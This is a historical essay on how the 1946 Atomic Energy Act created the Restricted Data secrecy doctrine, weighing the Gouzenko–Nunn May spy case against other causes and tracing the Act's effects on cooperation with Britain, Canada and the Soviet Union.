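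The Espionage Act had two gaps, though. First, a prosecutor had to convince a jury that the particular information concerned national defence, which was easy for a bomb component but harder for a measurement in nuclear physics or the design of a reactor meant to generate electricity. The Supreme Court had read "national defense" broadly in 1941, so this gap was narrower than the Army's unnamed spokesmen suggested in February 1946. Second, the Act did not set rules for who could see atomic information. Officials could set up clearances without a new law, as the Army had done during the war, but a civilian commission would need authority to impose them on its contractors.

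Congress left the Espionage Act in force and created the new crimes alongside it. Harold Urey had argued that the older law was enough for most violations. A report like Nunn May's is one way to test his view.

### One report under three laws

Suppose an American physicist in Chicago, in peacetime, gives a Soviet officer a report with four kinds of information: measurements of how readily uranium-233 splits, an explanation of how xenon shut down a reactor at Hanford and how the engineers overcame the problem, the daily output of the plants at Clinton and Hanford, and some facts from the published Smyth Report.

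| Part of the report | Espionage Act of 1917 | Bill of December 1945 | Act of August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-233 measurements | A crime if the jury finds a connection with defence | Basic science, free to publish | Restricted Data once the Commission lists uranium-233 as fissionable |
| Xenon and the remedy | Very probably a crime | The effect is basic science; the remedy is technical | Restricted Data |
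| Output of the plants | A crime | Unclear | Restricted Data |
| Facts from the Smyth Report | Probably no crime | Free to publish | Lawful if the Commission treats them as released |

Under the December bill, someone could argue that an output figure such as 400 grams of uranium-235 a day was basic science, because it described a "result capable of accomplishment" and not a process or technique. The same figure could have helped Moscow estimate how many bombs the United States had. McMahon cannot have intended to make it free to publish, and a court would probably have resisted that reading, but with little help from his definition. The physicist would probably have faced punishment only through the Espionage Act, and his lawyer could have pointed out that Congress had just declared part of the report free to publish.

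Under the final Act, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the xenon problem matters to national defence, because data on producing fissionable material are Restricted Data by definition. The Act named plutonium and enriched uranium-235 as fissionable material but left the Commission to add other substances. Until the Commission added uranium-233, the measurements of it might not have counted as Restricted Data unless they concerned weapons. The Act also had no exception for facts that were already public. Read literally, it made even parts of the Smyth Report secret until the Commission confirmed their release.

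The physicist's likely sentence hardly changes under the new law. If he had Nunn May's motives, it would be difficult to prove that he meant to injure the United States, so he would not face the death penalty. He plainly meant to give the Soviet Union an advantage, and the maximum for that was 20 years, the same as under the Espionage Act in peacetime. If a jury found only "reason to believe", he could face ten years, the sentence Nunn May received in London. Anyone who gave the Russians a similar report during the war, as Nunn May apparently did, would have faced a heavier maximum under the Espionage Act than under the new law.

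Urey was largely right in the case of a spy who handed over a technical report. The new Act made a conviction easier but added little to the punishment, and it changed much more for people who weren't spies.

Nunn May also gave Angelov two specks of uranium. These were not information, so they came under a different part of the Act, Section 5, which made it unlawful to transfer or export any amount of fissionable material without permission. Section 5 covered the enriched uranium-235 by name, but the uranium-233 was again covered only if the Commission had listed it.

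### A physicist working alone

Suppose a physicist has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Using textbooks and a slide rule, she works out a better way to make plutonium and wants to publish it.

The government would have had a weak case against her under the Espionage Act, unless she had taken the work to a foreign embassy. No official had entrusted her with anything, and she could argue that publishing an ordinary scientific paper was not espionage. McMahon's first bill would have treated her theory as basic science. The details of her process might have counted as technical information, but the bill apparently had no penalty of its own for publishing them.

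Under the final Act, her calculation is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Making it is not a crime, and section 10 has no penalty for keeping it. But if she sends it to a journal, she communicates it with good reason to believe that foreign governments will find it useful. Quist points out that she could lose the right to possess her own work because she has no clearance to see it.

Wellerstein thinks the men who wrote the Act had not considered such a person, because the government already had a near-monopoly on atomic technology. He is probably right about their intentions. The government owned the fissionable material and nearly all the plants, so most useful data would come from its own programme. But the Act also required the Commission to support independent research, and owning all the uranium would not give the government ownership of everyone's calculations. Some physicists saw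 this difficulty at once. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a manuscript that nine young physicists wrote soon after the war to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript quickly became a test of how freely people could discuss the bomb.

For thirty years officials mostly got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950 *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The Commission asked for cuts. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and they stopped. Neither episode led to a ruling on whether the government could have forced the magazine or the companies to comply.

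Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept the doctrine of Restricted Data. It widened the definition of nuclear material to cover fuel for fusion, the process behind the hydrogen bomb, and made release somewhat easier. The Commission could now publish data if doing so posed no "undue risk", whereas the old Act had allowed publication only if it did no harm to defence. The Commission also had to review its secrets continuously.

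### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants, partly to show that the secrecy protected much less than people supposed. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of how he had obtained it, and asked a federal court to stop publication.

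Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. American courts almost never block publication in advance, but Warren thought wrongly allowing it here might help another country build a hydrogen bomb. He also accepted that the ban on communicating Restricted Data applied to publication. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with essentially the same information. The government dropped its case and the magazine published Morland's article.

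Quist identifies the Progressive case as the only time the government had taken a private party to court for refusing to comply with its rules on Restricted Data. It is a weak precedent because a preliminary injunction is provisional, and Warren based his on the exceptional danger of this weapon as well as on the statute. His decision does not establish that the government could suppress a harmless calculation merely because it fits the definition. In practice, the injunction bound the magazine but could not stop other people from reaching the same answer. Wellerstein thinks the doctrine is probably unconstitutional, and no higher court decided the question in this case.

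The doctrine remains part of American law. According to the online encyclopedia article *Born secret*, the Department of Energy, which now administers the rules, has called it controversial. Wellerstein finds that in practice the government has mostly treated Restricted Data as one more grade of classification, because its few attempts to enforce the unusual parts ran into problems that were nearly impossible to overcome. Under the department's rules, scientists can openly study new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows reasonable promise of producing useful amounts of nuclear material.

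Since 1998 the department's regulations have also required that any decision to treat privately produced information as Restricted Data be made personally, and in writing, by the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary. The Secretary first made such a decision on 26 June 2001, for information about SILEX, a method of separating isotopes with lasers. In theory he was only recognising that the information had been secret all along. For a private inventor, though, the rule works much like ordinary classification, because a named official has to make a decision before the government treats her work as secret.

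## How much of the change the spy case caused

McMahon's bill became a secrecy measure in the nine weeks between the Ottawa arrests of 15 February 1946 and his committee's report of 19 April. The timing suggests that the arrests contributed to the change, but it does not show how much, because the Soviet Union alarmed Americans in several other ways during those weeks, and many members of Congress had wanted strict secrecy before they heard about any spies.

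### What historians have concluded

Wellerstein gives the case the most weight. When a reader asked him how a law friendly to science came to include the idea of Restricted Data, he answered that the Gouzenko scare had made McMahon and others "change their tune a bit". In the article itself he goes further, crediting the news with "dashing the anti-secrecy lobby onto the rocks". He also explains that nobody fought the new clause because by April the scientists' movement had lost momentum, and its members mainly wanted Congress to pass something that did not put the military in charge. These explanations are compatible, since the scare influenced the people who wrote the clause and the lost momentum affected those who might have stopped it. But if the lobby was already tired, even a minor scandal could have defeated it.

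Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* gives the spy news a smaller role. He reads the legislative history as showing that Congress cared much more about controlling atomic information than about spreading it. Members already doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough, and the spy news reinforced their doubts. His main explanation is that nobody could separate atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science, an argument senators were hearing in January. If he is right, Congress might have passed much the same law without Gouzenko. As a slower cause, Quist suggests that peacetime controls had come to seem less strange to leading academic scientists because so many of them had spent the war inside a secret project.

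Atomic Archive's short account of the bill does not mention the spies and describes the opposition through Groves's objections to weak security and civilian custody of weapons. A brief history has to omit things, so this is only weak evidence against the scandal's importance. More usefully, Molinaro writes that the defection gave Western governments a "justification" for stronger espionage laws, which implies that some officials already wanted them. He adds that the officials involved thought the leaks were a small threat, except for Nunn May's, so the damage does not explain the strength of the reaction.

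Quist and others rely on *The New World* (1962), by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, for the committee's history. Hewlett was the Atomic Energy Commission's chief historian and had access to its classified files. The President and the Bomb's *Hewlett and Anderson 1962* recommends treating the book as a "first draft", partly because Hewlett said that Commission officials could modify it. The Commission enforced the rules on Restricted Data, so it was hardly a neutral judge of why Congress had adopted them. Later accounts that agree with one another may also all be repeating this one book.

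### Public opinion before and after the arrests

George Gallup's institute surveyed Americans on both sides of February 1946, but the surviving figures answer different questions:

| Date | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | The country's most important problem in the next year | Jobs 42%; strikes 32%; controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
| Late 1945 | Giving the United Nations control of the bomb | 71% opposed |
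| Late 1945 | Whether the United States could keep the secret | 65% sure that it could not |
| 15–24 March 1946 | Whether people approved of "the policy Russia is following in world affairs" | 71% disapproved; 7% approved; 22% had no opinion |
| May 1946 | Continuing to make atomic bombs | 61% in favour |

Gallup collected the two figures for late 1945, which appear in TIME's *In a Locked Room*, before the public knew anything about Gouzenko. Most Americans already opposed the more ambitious kind of sharing. The National WWII Museum says the public generally supported the scientists on both civilian control and replacing secrecy with international cooperation. The letters to the Senate in March 1946 support the claim about civilian control, but Gallup's figures cast doubt on the claim about international cooperation.

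Both answers came from the same poll, so at least 36 per cent of respondents opposed United Nations control and were also sure that the secret would get out (71 + 65 − 100 = 36). Since these people did not expect an American monopoly to last, they may have opposed sharing because they wanted to keep a temporary lead or distrusted the United Nations. News that a spy had passed on some of the secret would have confirmed what they already expected.

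The legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, whom Quist quotes, suggested in 1950 that many Americans had "considerable faith in the feasibility of keeping secrets" because the government had so successfully kept the bomb secret from them. The poll suggests that by late 1945 the public had less of this faith than he thought, though it was probably stronger in the Senate.

The 71 per cent figure does not directly measure how people felt about McMahon's first bill, though. The bill proposed letting American physicists publish research such as measurements of the uranium nucleus, and somebody could be happy with that while opposing giving the bomb to the United Nations, which the bill did not propose.

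Interviews for the March survey began a month after the arrests, on the day the Royal Commission named its second group of detainees. Yet Gallup (1946), in *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds*, attributed the result to the long quarrel over Iran and did not mention the spy case. Half of the respondents wanted the government to be firm in some way, and 44 per cent wanted it to hold Russia to its agreements. None of the answers he published concerned atomic secrets. Gallup was interpreting a single survey, without earlier answers to the same question for comparison, so he had not proved that Iran caused the disapproval. But he would probably have mentioned the Canadian arrests if they had dominated people's thinking about Russia.

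William Lydgate, the editor of the Gallup Poll, compared surveys taken just after the war with others from a year later. In a passage reproduced by Old Magazine Articles, he wrote that within a year of Japan's surrender "almost nobody thought Russia would co-operate with us", and fewer than half of voters were satisfied with the progress of the United Nations. The spy case may have contributed to this twelve-month decline in confidence, but these figures show no sudden break in February.

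Support for making bombs also kept rising after the scandal had left the front pages. TIME later reported that the share in favour had grown from 61 to 70 per cent, even though fewer people than before thought developing the bomb had been a good idea. The February scandal alone is a poor explanation for an increase that continued long afterwards.

Legislators may also not have followed public opinion closely on this subject. Eberhart (2020), an article republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that 98 per cent of Americans in national surveys from June and August 1946 had heard of the bomb. But in October 1945 only 2 per cent had named its control as the country's most important problem. Senators could expect voters to have heard of atomic energy but not expect many to vote on it, which probably gave organised letter-writers more influence than their numbers would suggest.

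Members of Congress's actions in committee are better evidence of their views than polls of their constituents. The House Military Affairs Committee had approved the May–Johnson bill, which had its own prison terms for security offences, in November 1945, so the House did not need Pearson's broadcast to persuade it that secrecy was important. The larger change took place in the Senate's Special Committee, whose chairman, McMahon, had sponsored the more open bill. If the scandal changed minds, it was probably mostly those of McMahon and his allies, because so many other members already agreed with the Army about secrecy.

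### What had hardened before February

On 9 August 1945, four weeks before Gouzenko left the embassy, Truman told radio listeners that Britain and the United States did not intend to reveal how to make the bomb until they had found a way to control it. American policy kept that condition for the rest of the year, including in the declaration with Attlee and King, and even McMahon's December bill kept some control over technical information. The spy case cannot explain why the final Act restricted the methods of producing plutonium, because nobody with power in Washington had proposed to release them.

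Whether basic science would be free was still unsettled, and McMahon's bill was already facing objections on that point in January. W. H. Davis and Senator Johnson had both told the committee that science could not be separated from its uses. Their testimony weakened the case for the December text but did not determine what would replace it. The committee could have listed the most sensitive subjects and freed everything else, or given the Commission the power to classify documents in the ordinary way. After the arrests, it chose instead to start with nearly everything secret.

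Wellerstein writes that the Restricted Data clause was the last of several awkward attempts, but he does not date them. A January draft with the same broad definition would make the scandal look almost unnecessary to the change, while drafts that grew stricter after 15 February would strongly support his view. The public versions of December and April are consistent with either possibility.

According to the citations in Quist, Secretary of War Robert Patterson testified during sessions held between 7 and 14 February, after Pearson's first broadcast but before the arrests. Groves testified in the next group of sessions, on 18, 19 and 27 February, when the suspects were already in the barracks and the story had been widely reported. On the 18th, the *Pittsburgh Press* carried Army officers' complaints to reporters about weak legal protection, under a headline about leaks endangering "American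 supremacy" (reproduced in *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*). Congress had already been worrying about the Espionage Act, so the officers were applying a familiar complaint to a new event, much as Quist describes.

### Stalin, Churchill and Iran

On 9 February, six days after Pearson's broadcast, Stalin gave a speech in Moscow that blamed capitalism for the world wars and promised a new programme of industrial growth. Many Americans took it as a sign that the wartime alliance was over. On 22 February George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington his "Long Telegram", which argued that the Soviet government saw itself as permanently in conflict with the West and that the United States would have to resist it firmly. The telegram was secret, so it could influence officials like Byrnes but not the public.

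Churchill spoke at Fulton, Missouri, on 5 March, with Truman on the platform. He is remembered for the phrase "iron curtain", but he also argued that it would be wrong to entrust the secrets of the bomb to the United Nations while it was so young. Senators could read about the speech in the newspapers. Soviet troops had also stayed in Iran past 2 March, the agreed date for their departure, and the dispute went on for most of the month.

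Americans could want firmness toward Russia without wanting a special arrangement with the British. In Gallup's March survey, 68 per cent of respondents had heard or read about Churchill's Fulton speech. Forty per cent of the whole sample disapproved of his proposal for a close partnership between Britain and the United States, and 18 per cent approved.

All these events came before the committee's April report, so the Act's content is better evidence than the order of events for separating their effects from those of the spy case. Stalin's speech and the dispute over Iran gave legislators reasons to keep information from the Soviet Union, but no reason to think that a physicist with a valid clearance might pass it on from an Allied laboratory. The FBI checks and the new crimes for people who held secrets lawfully addressed that danger, so they are the parts of the Act most likely to have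 been influenced by Nunn May's case. The broad definition of Restricted Data is less connected to him, because senators worried about Iran and persuaded by the January testimony could have written it even if they had never heard of him.

Even this division is rough. The spy news probably made some Americans read Stalin's speech more suspiciously, and the Iran crisis probably kept the Canadian case in the public's mind longer. Gallup asked about Russia's policy as a whole, so his figures do not show how much each grievance contributed.

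The spy news did not have to lead to secrecy. *Spy Story*, an editorial in the New Zealand Listener of 8 March 1946, argued that the sooner the atomic secret came under international control, the fewer spy scares there would be. That required an agreement with Moscow, and few American legislators would have found the argument persuasive while Soviet troops were still in Iran. The other events of March therefore probably influenced which lesson Congress took from the arrests.

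### Whether the scientists were tired

The flood of letters against Vandenberg's military board makes it hard to believe that the movement had simply worn itself out. In March, with the Canadian case still in the news, the scientists and their allies could still fight a clause if they thought it dangerous enough.

The scientists' priorities explain their silence on Restricted Data better than exhaustion does. They had spent six months telling the public that soldiers should not run atomic energy, which was much easier to explain to voters than the definition of Restricted Data. Attacking the definition would also have meant attacking McMahon's bill, when the likely alternative was a bill closer to the Army's.

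Scientists also had reason to fear suspicion. In the *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, the historian Gregg Herken writes that some of them tried to forestall it by quietly cooperating with the FBI. Willie Higinbotham, who ran the Washington office of the scientists' federation, met agents every week and briefed them on the National Committee on Atomic Information, an allied group that the FBI suspected of Communist connections. The federation was in a poor position to campaign against secrecy while the head of its Washington office was reporting on an ally, although Herken does not connect the meetings with the April clause in that note.

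### What the scandal failed to produce

The spy scare does not seem to have settled the whole argument. The Army won on secrecy, but civilians kept control of both the Commission and the finished weapons, even though opponents had used the Canadian case against civilian control in the House debate.

The government also continued to pursue international control. On 16 March, a month after the arrests, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, completed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). The committee proposed an international authority over uranium and dangerous atomic activities, and accepted that the United States would have to disclose information that other countries did not have. The United States would do so in stages, beginning with what governments needed to judge whether the plan could work. Groves was a member of the committee,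 so he could evidently support controlled disclosure under a treaty while opposing the freedom that McMahon had offered scientists at home.

Wellerstein recounts that in July the United States invited Soviet observers to the atomic tests at Bikini, though it kept the bombs themselves secret. None of this suggests that the government had decided in February to end all dealings with Moscow on atomic matters.

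The scandal had a lasting effect on the secrecy rules, where most legislators already leaned toward the Army's view and nobody organised much resistance. Its effect on military control, which the scientists did resist, was only temporary. A similar campaign against the Restricted Data clause might have softened it, but would have faced a much larger majority in favour of secrecy.

### The causal chain

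The spy case could influence the Act because the news broke while senators were still working on the bill, and this timing is well documented. Truman had known about the spying since September and still endorsed McMahon's bill on 1 February, so the spying alone had not changed his position. Publicity added new pressure. If Pearson had broken the story a year later, the bill would already have been law, and supporters of secrecy would have needed a new bill to make use of the story.

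Officials who already wanted stricter secrecy then used the case to push for it. Groves's testimony to the senators, his letter to Hickenlooper and the Army's complaints to reporters are good evidence of this. This account holds even if Groves did not start the publicity. Herken writes only that he "may have been" the source of a leak to a Washington columnist.

The claim that the news changed the April text is partly an inference. The bill became stricter after the arrests, and Wellerstein attributes some of that change to the scare. But the January testimony and the crisis with the Soviet Union also pushed the senators toward stricter rules. Whether to keep basic science secret was still unsettled, and the case probably tipped that question toward secrecy. It very probably contributed to the harsher penalties and the FBI checks. It had little to do with the controls on production methods,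 which Truman had announced before Gouzenko defected.

The scientists then accepted secrecy to get civilian control. Their campaign against the military board and Wellerstein's account of what they wanted support this reading, but do not establish an explicit bargain, which would require someone to have offered the exchange. The scientists may simply have decided that the bill was the best they could get.

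The last step in the argument, that the secrecy rules lasted, is the best supported. Congress carried them into the 1954 Act, eight years after the arrests, and the category of Restricted Data is still law. Even if public alarm faded, removing the rules required another majority in Congress.

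## What the Act did to cooperation with Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union

The British and Canadians, who had helped produce some of the secrets, were the first foreigners to lose access under the new secrecy rules. Their exchange of information with the United States had already broken down in April 1946, more than three months before Truman signed the Act. The Soviet Union had no such exchange. Its place in American plans depended on international control of atomic energy, and talks on that continued for two years after news of the spy case broke.

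### The promise of "full and effective" cooperation

The three leaders' memorandum of November 1945 had left "full and effective cooperation" undefined. During Attlee's visit, Groves and Sir John Anderson, the minister who had supervised Britain's wartime project, signed a longer paper to guide the Combined Policy Committee. The paper applied the phrase only to basic scientific research. The committee would have to approve, case by case, any help with designing and running plants.

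The committee discussed this paper in December. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that Secretary of War Patterson wanted a new document to replace the Quebec Agreement completely. The members appointed Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to write it as an executive agreement, which a President can make without Senate approval. According to Arneson, the American draft provided for full cooperation in sharing the information each country needed for its own atomic programme. Its terms were far more generous than those of the paper Groves had signed in November.

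The committee met again at four in the afternoon on 15 February 1946, a few hours after the raids in Ottawa. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of the year's documents, gives the date. The American objections to the draft concerned Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, not the raids. The article requires member states to register their international agreements, and the American members thought this would apply to a new agreement with Britain, making it public just before the talks on international control.

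The British then announced that they would build large reactors to make plutonium. This gave the Americans a military reason to object, because an enemy could reach plants in Britain much more easily than plants in Washington state. In April the British suggested recording the cooperation in the committee's minutes instead of signing an agreement. The Americans answered that this would still change the Quebec arrangement and need registering, and the Canadian member supported them. The committee deadlocked on 15 April.

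The American concern for the United Nations was selective. In December the same committee had reaffirmed a policy of seeking exclusive control of uranium deposits wherever they were, which also went against the spirit of international control. Roitto (2015) argues that the Americans seem to have held back to strengthen their own position in the postwar world. That fits their refusal to help with the plants Britain needed while they remained willing to cooperate on uranium, which they needed themselves.

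### Attlee's appeal to Truman

Attlee wrote to Truman the next day. He argued that "full and effective" cooperation had to mean a full exchange of information and a fair division of uranium. The engineering knowledge had accumulated in the United States only because the allies had agreed to build the plants there during the war.

Truman refused on 20 April. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs, quotes at length from his refusal. He told Attlee that the Quebec Agreement had never obliged the United States to help Britain build a plant after the war. He said nobody had told him that the November memorandum created such an obligation, and that if anyone had, he "would not have signed". He also didn't want people to say that he had promised Britain an atomic plant the morning after calling for international control.

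Truman's argument about the November memorandum was stronger than Britain's, because Anderson had accepted the narrow reading in writing. The Hyde Park paper of 1944 supported Britain's case much better, since it promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes. Even under the narrow reading, the committee could approve help with plants, but Truman offered none.

Attlee also asked Mackenzie King to back him. Acheson (1946) reported on 6 May, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, that King had declined. The Canadian embassy instead wrote that Canada's conduct showed how King understood the promise. Canada gave the Americans full information about the Chalk River reactor, where an American official was permanently stationed. Acheson thought the letter was meant to avoid interpreting the promise. The letter still implied a broad interpretation,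 because Canada was sharing exactly the kind of plant information that Truman was refusing to give Britain.

Attlee tried again in a telegram on 7 June. He wrote that British scientists had joined the American project believing that its results would be open to them, and that this had left Britain free to concentrate on radar and jet engines. He asked for full information "with all proper precautions" for security. In the messages Truman describes, neither man came closer than that phrase to mentioning Nunn May, whom a London court had sentenced five weeks earlier. Truman may have thought it tactless to mention a spy whom Britain had vetted, but he gave other reasons for refusing, which were enough to explain his decision. He put off answering the telegram because Congress was still working on the McMahon bill.

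### From a refusal to a crime

Until August 1946, Truman could have reversed his refusal to share atomic information with Britain. The Act then made that refusal law, with no exception for wartime partners, and an official who gave Britain Restricted Data on his own authority risked prison.

In January 1947, Makins called on the new Atomic Energy Commission, where Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, read parts of the Act aloud to him. All five agreed that the law forbade them to continue the wartime partnership, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history. Makins then suggested to Acheson that the Americans could get round the law by handing over what the partners had learned before the Act, or by treating the bomb as part of the ordinary exchange of defence information. Acheson would not consider either idea.

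### McMahon's remark of 1952

Churchill became prime minister again in 1951. On 8 January 1952 he showed McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington, and McMahon reportedly said:

> "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act."

McMahon died that July, so the remark rests on Churchill's account. Churchill confirmed the date of the meeting to the House of Commons in April 1954, but when a member asked whether he considered his summary of the conversation accurate, he avoided the question on a point of procedure (Hansard, 1954). The remark was useful to Churchill because he wanted Congress to relax the Act. State Department papers from before the Bermuda conference of December 1953 describe him as still "very much rankled" by what he saw as an American retreat from the wartime agreement. The University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January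 1954* explains that he was planning a history of the partnership to persuade Congress to make the change. He believed that Congress had passed the Act without knowing how closely the two countries had worked together.

Congress did not know about the wartime agreements when it passed the Act. No member was officially told of them until 12 May 1947, nine months after the Act became law, when Acheson informed the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. A week earlier Senator Tom Connally had been astonished to learn that the British knew how to make the bomb, although Truman had announced in August 1945 that British scientists had worked on it.

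But the committee's reaction makes McMahon's remark hard to accept as it stands. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper, who had helped to write the Act, were outraged that Roosevelt had given Britain a veto over the use of the bomb. They urged Truman to end the agreement and wanted Britain to give up its share of uranium from the Belgian Congo in return for economic aid. Hickenlooper called the arrangement "intolerable". The two senators were angry about the veto and the uranium, not the exchange of science, but if they had seen the agreement in the spring of 1946, they might well have written a clause to cancel it. The United States also needed some law on atomic energy, so the most Britain could have gained was an exemption.

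Truman, Byrnes, Patterson and Groves refused Attlee in April, even though they all knew about the Quebec Agreement, because they were protecting the talks at the United Nations and did not want plutonium plants in Britain. Having just refused him, they had little reason to ask Congress to exempt Britain. The senators did not know that Roosevelt had promised anything, so they had no reason to propose an exemption themselves.

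The Nunn May case probably made an exemption for Britain less likely. Groves's testimony about him could easily have convinced the senators that British security was poor. At talks with the Americans in December 1962, a British speaker said that the partnership had run into "the incidents of spies in Great Britain and the McMahon Act" (National Security Archive, 1962). This is weak evidence that spying affected the Act in 1946, because the speaker could also have been thinking of Klaus Fuchs, whom the British caught in 1950. Without the Nunn May case, Britain would still have lost the argument in the Combined Policy Committee and would most likely have had no exemption in the Act.

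### The British bomb

The British had started planning for their own bomb well before the Act, which people often blame for their decision to build it. The historian Andrew Brown dates their contingency plans for making plutonium to September 1945, and they announced the large reactors before the Act passed. Attlee's government wanted the Americans to supply it with either bombs or the information to start its own production, at least until international control came into force. By the end of 1946 it had neither, and the talks at the United Nations were failing.

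In January 1947 Attlee and a few senior ministers secretly decided to make the bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. The Act made the decision easier because it had ruled out relying on American help, but Bevin's argument would have applied even if the Americans had shared reactor designs more freely.

The exclusion mainly slowed Britain's atomic program and made it more expensive. Makins told Acheson that American information was not indispensable but would spare the British from solving problems the Americans had already solved. Britain tested its first bomb off Australia in October 1952. American secrecy had not prevented this, partly because so many British scientists had worked on the wartime project.

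### The uranium bargain of 1948

The Americans reopened the exchange with Britain because they needed uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally. Britain had no large plants yet, so its share piled up unused, while the American plants faced a shortage. In September 1947 the Commission's staff estimated that without British ore those plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity.

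The Act was an obstacle to offering Britain information in return. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, and Herbert Marks, its general counsel, thought section 10 might permit it. That section required the Commission to control Restricted Data so as to "assure the common defense and security". They reasoned that the Act could allow sharing information with Britain if doing so made the United States safer, although the senators had included that phrase to protect secrets.

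The three governments approved the arrangement, called the modus vivendi, on 7 January 1948:

| Subject | What they agreed |
|---|---|
| Uranium | All Congo ore for 1948 and 1949 went to the United States, with British stocks to cover any shortage |
| Use of the bomb | Britain gave up its veto |
| Information | Nine areas, including health and safety, radioisotopes, the chemistry of extracting metals, and some reactor designs |
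| Canada | The United States supplied uranium metal for Canadian reactors |

In its agreement with the United States, known as the modus vivendi, Britain gave up a great deal in return for cooperation on a rather short list of subjects. According to a letter to Churchill catalogued by the University of Cambridge, the Americans wanted to drop the clause on using the bomb because Congress had not been told about it and it went beyond the President's powers. Edmund Gullion, the American official who suggested the name "modus vivendi", privately thought it apt because diplomats used the term mostly for agreements between adversaries who had to get along.

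The arrangement ran into trouble within months. In the summer of 1948 three American scientists visited British laboratories and reported that the planned reactors were better suited to making plutonium than electricity. The British had never hidden this, but it alarmed Strauss, who feared that information could leak from Britain or that an invader could capture British bombs and plants. Then Hickenlooper learned that the Commission's staff had authorised Cyril Smith, a metallurgist on his way to England, to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium". Officials telephoned and cabled across the Atlantic and reached Smith before he had visited the British laboratory, so he had given nothing away, but the episode left the programme, in Hewlett and Duncan's words, "almost in shambles".

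In September 1948 Donald Carpenter, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, told F. N. Woodward, the head of the British scientific mission, that some Americans feared data given to Britain might reach Moscow. Woodward replied that Britain had repeatedly invited the Americans to inspect its security precautions, and that they had not come. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been objecting since early 1947 that stocks of ore and plants in Britain would be too close to a potential enemy, a concern that applied however trustworthy British scientists were.

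### Why Congress relented in 1958

Full exchange of weapon information did not begin for another ten years. By then Britain had much more to offer. It had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and it had been a base for American bombers since 1948. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which convinced many Americans that they were falling behind and that allies should not repeat each other's work.

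Strauss, who had fought the exchange in 1948, now chaired the Commission. In January 1958 he proposed letting the President share nuclear information with allies that made "substantial and material contributions" to defence. Congress amended the law that summer and reserved the most sensitive weapon information for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July.

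By 1958, two of the reasons for keeping atomic information from Britain no longer applied. Britain already had the bomb, and nobody was trying to protect talks on international control. The fear of British spies was more justified than in 1946, because the public now knew about Fuchs. Congress still let the United States share the information, which suggests that the spy cases mattered less than what each country needed from the other.

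### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

Before the spy ring became public, Truman wanted the new law to allow for an international agreement on atomic energy. In his letter to McMahon of 1 February 1946, held by the Truman Library, he asked that the new commission be able to carry out any such agreement "at once". A committee under Acheson and a board of consultants led by Lilienthal were already working on a proposal.

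The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, including uranium mines, refineries and the plants that made plutonium. Countries could still carry out safer work under licence. The report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because they would have to watch every national plant and guess what each government meant to do with it. If only the authority was allowed to run a plutonium plant, a national one would be a violation in itself, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

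Supporters of international control kept arguing for it after the spy news. An archive entry, *Page 35 from Truman. Papers of HST. Official File. OF 680* (2023), describes the April issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which discussed the report alongside a draft convention by Chicago scientists that also called for an international agency. The British government was less enthusiastic. Attlee told the House of Commons on 8 April that he understood the report did not express the American government's views, and he declined to comment (Hansard, 1946). DFAT's *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* records that he told Commonwealth leaders that year that he was sceptical of control through international inspectors and expected any system to grow in stages.

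Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and he insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Lilienthal doubted that this was worth adding. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted all countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later. At the end of the year, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

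It is hard to see the spy case's influence in either plan. Acheson's group still offered to disclose information a month after the arrests. Baruch's additions dealt with governments that broke a treaty after signing it. The Gouzenko case could have led people to support those additions, but so could events in Iran.

The case may have had more influence on how far Truman could compromise. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that he was at first willing to consider cooperating with Moscow but came to see it as politically ruinous, particularly once the public heard about atomic spies. The spy news probably did push him away from cooperation, but most Americans already opposed United Nations control before Pearson's broadcast, so the political danger was not new.

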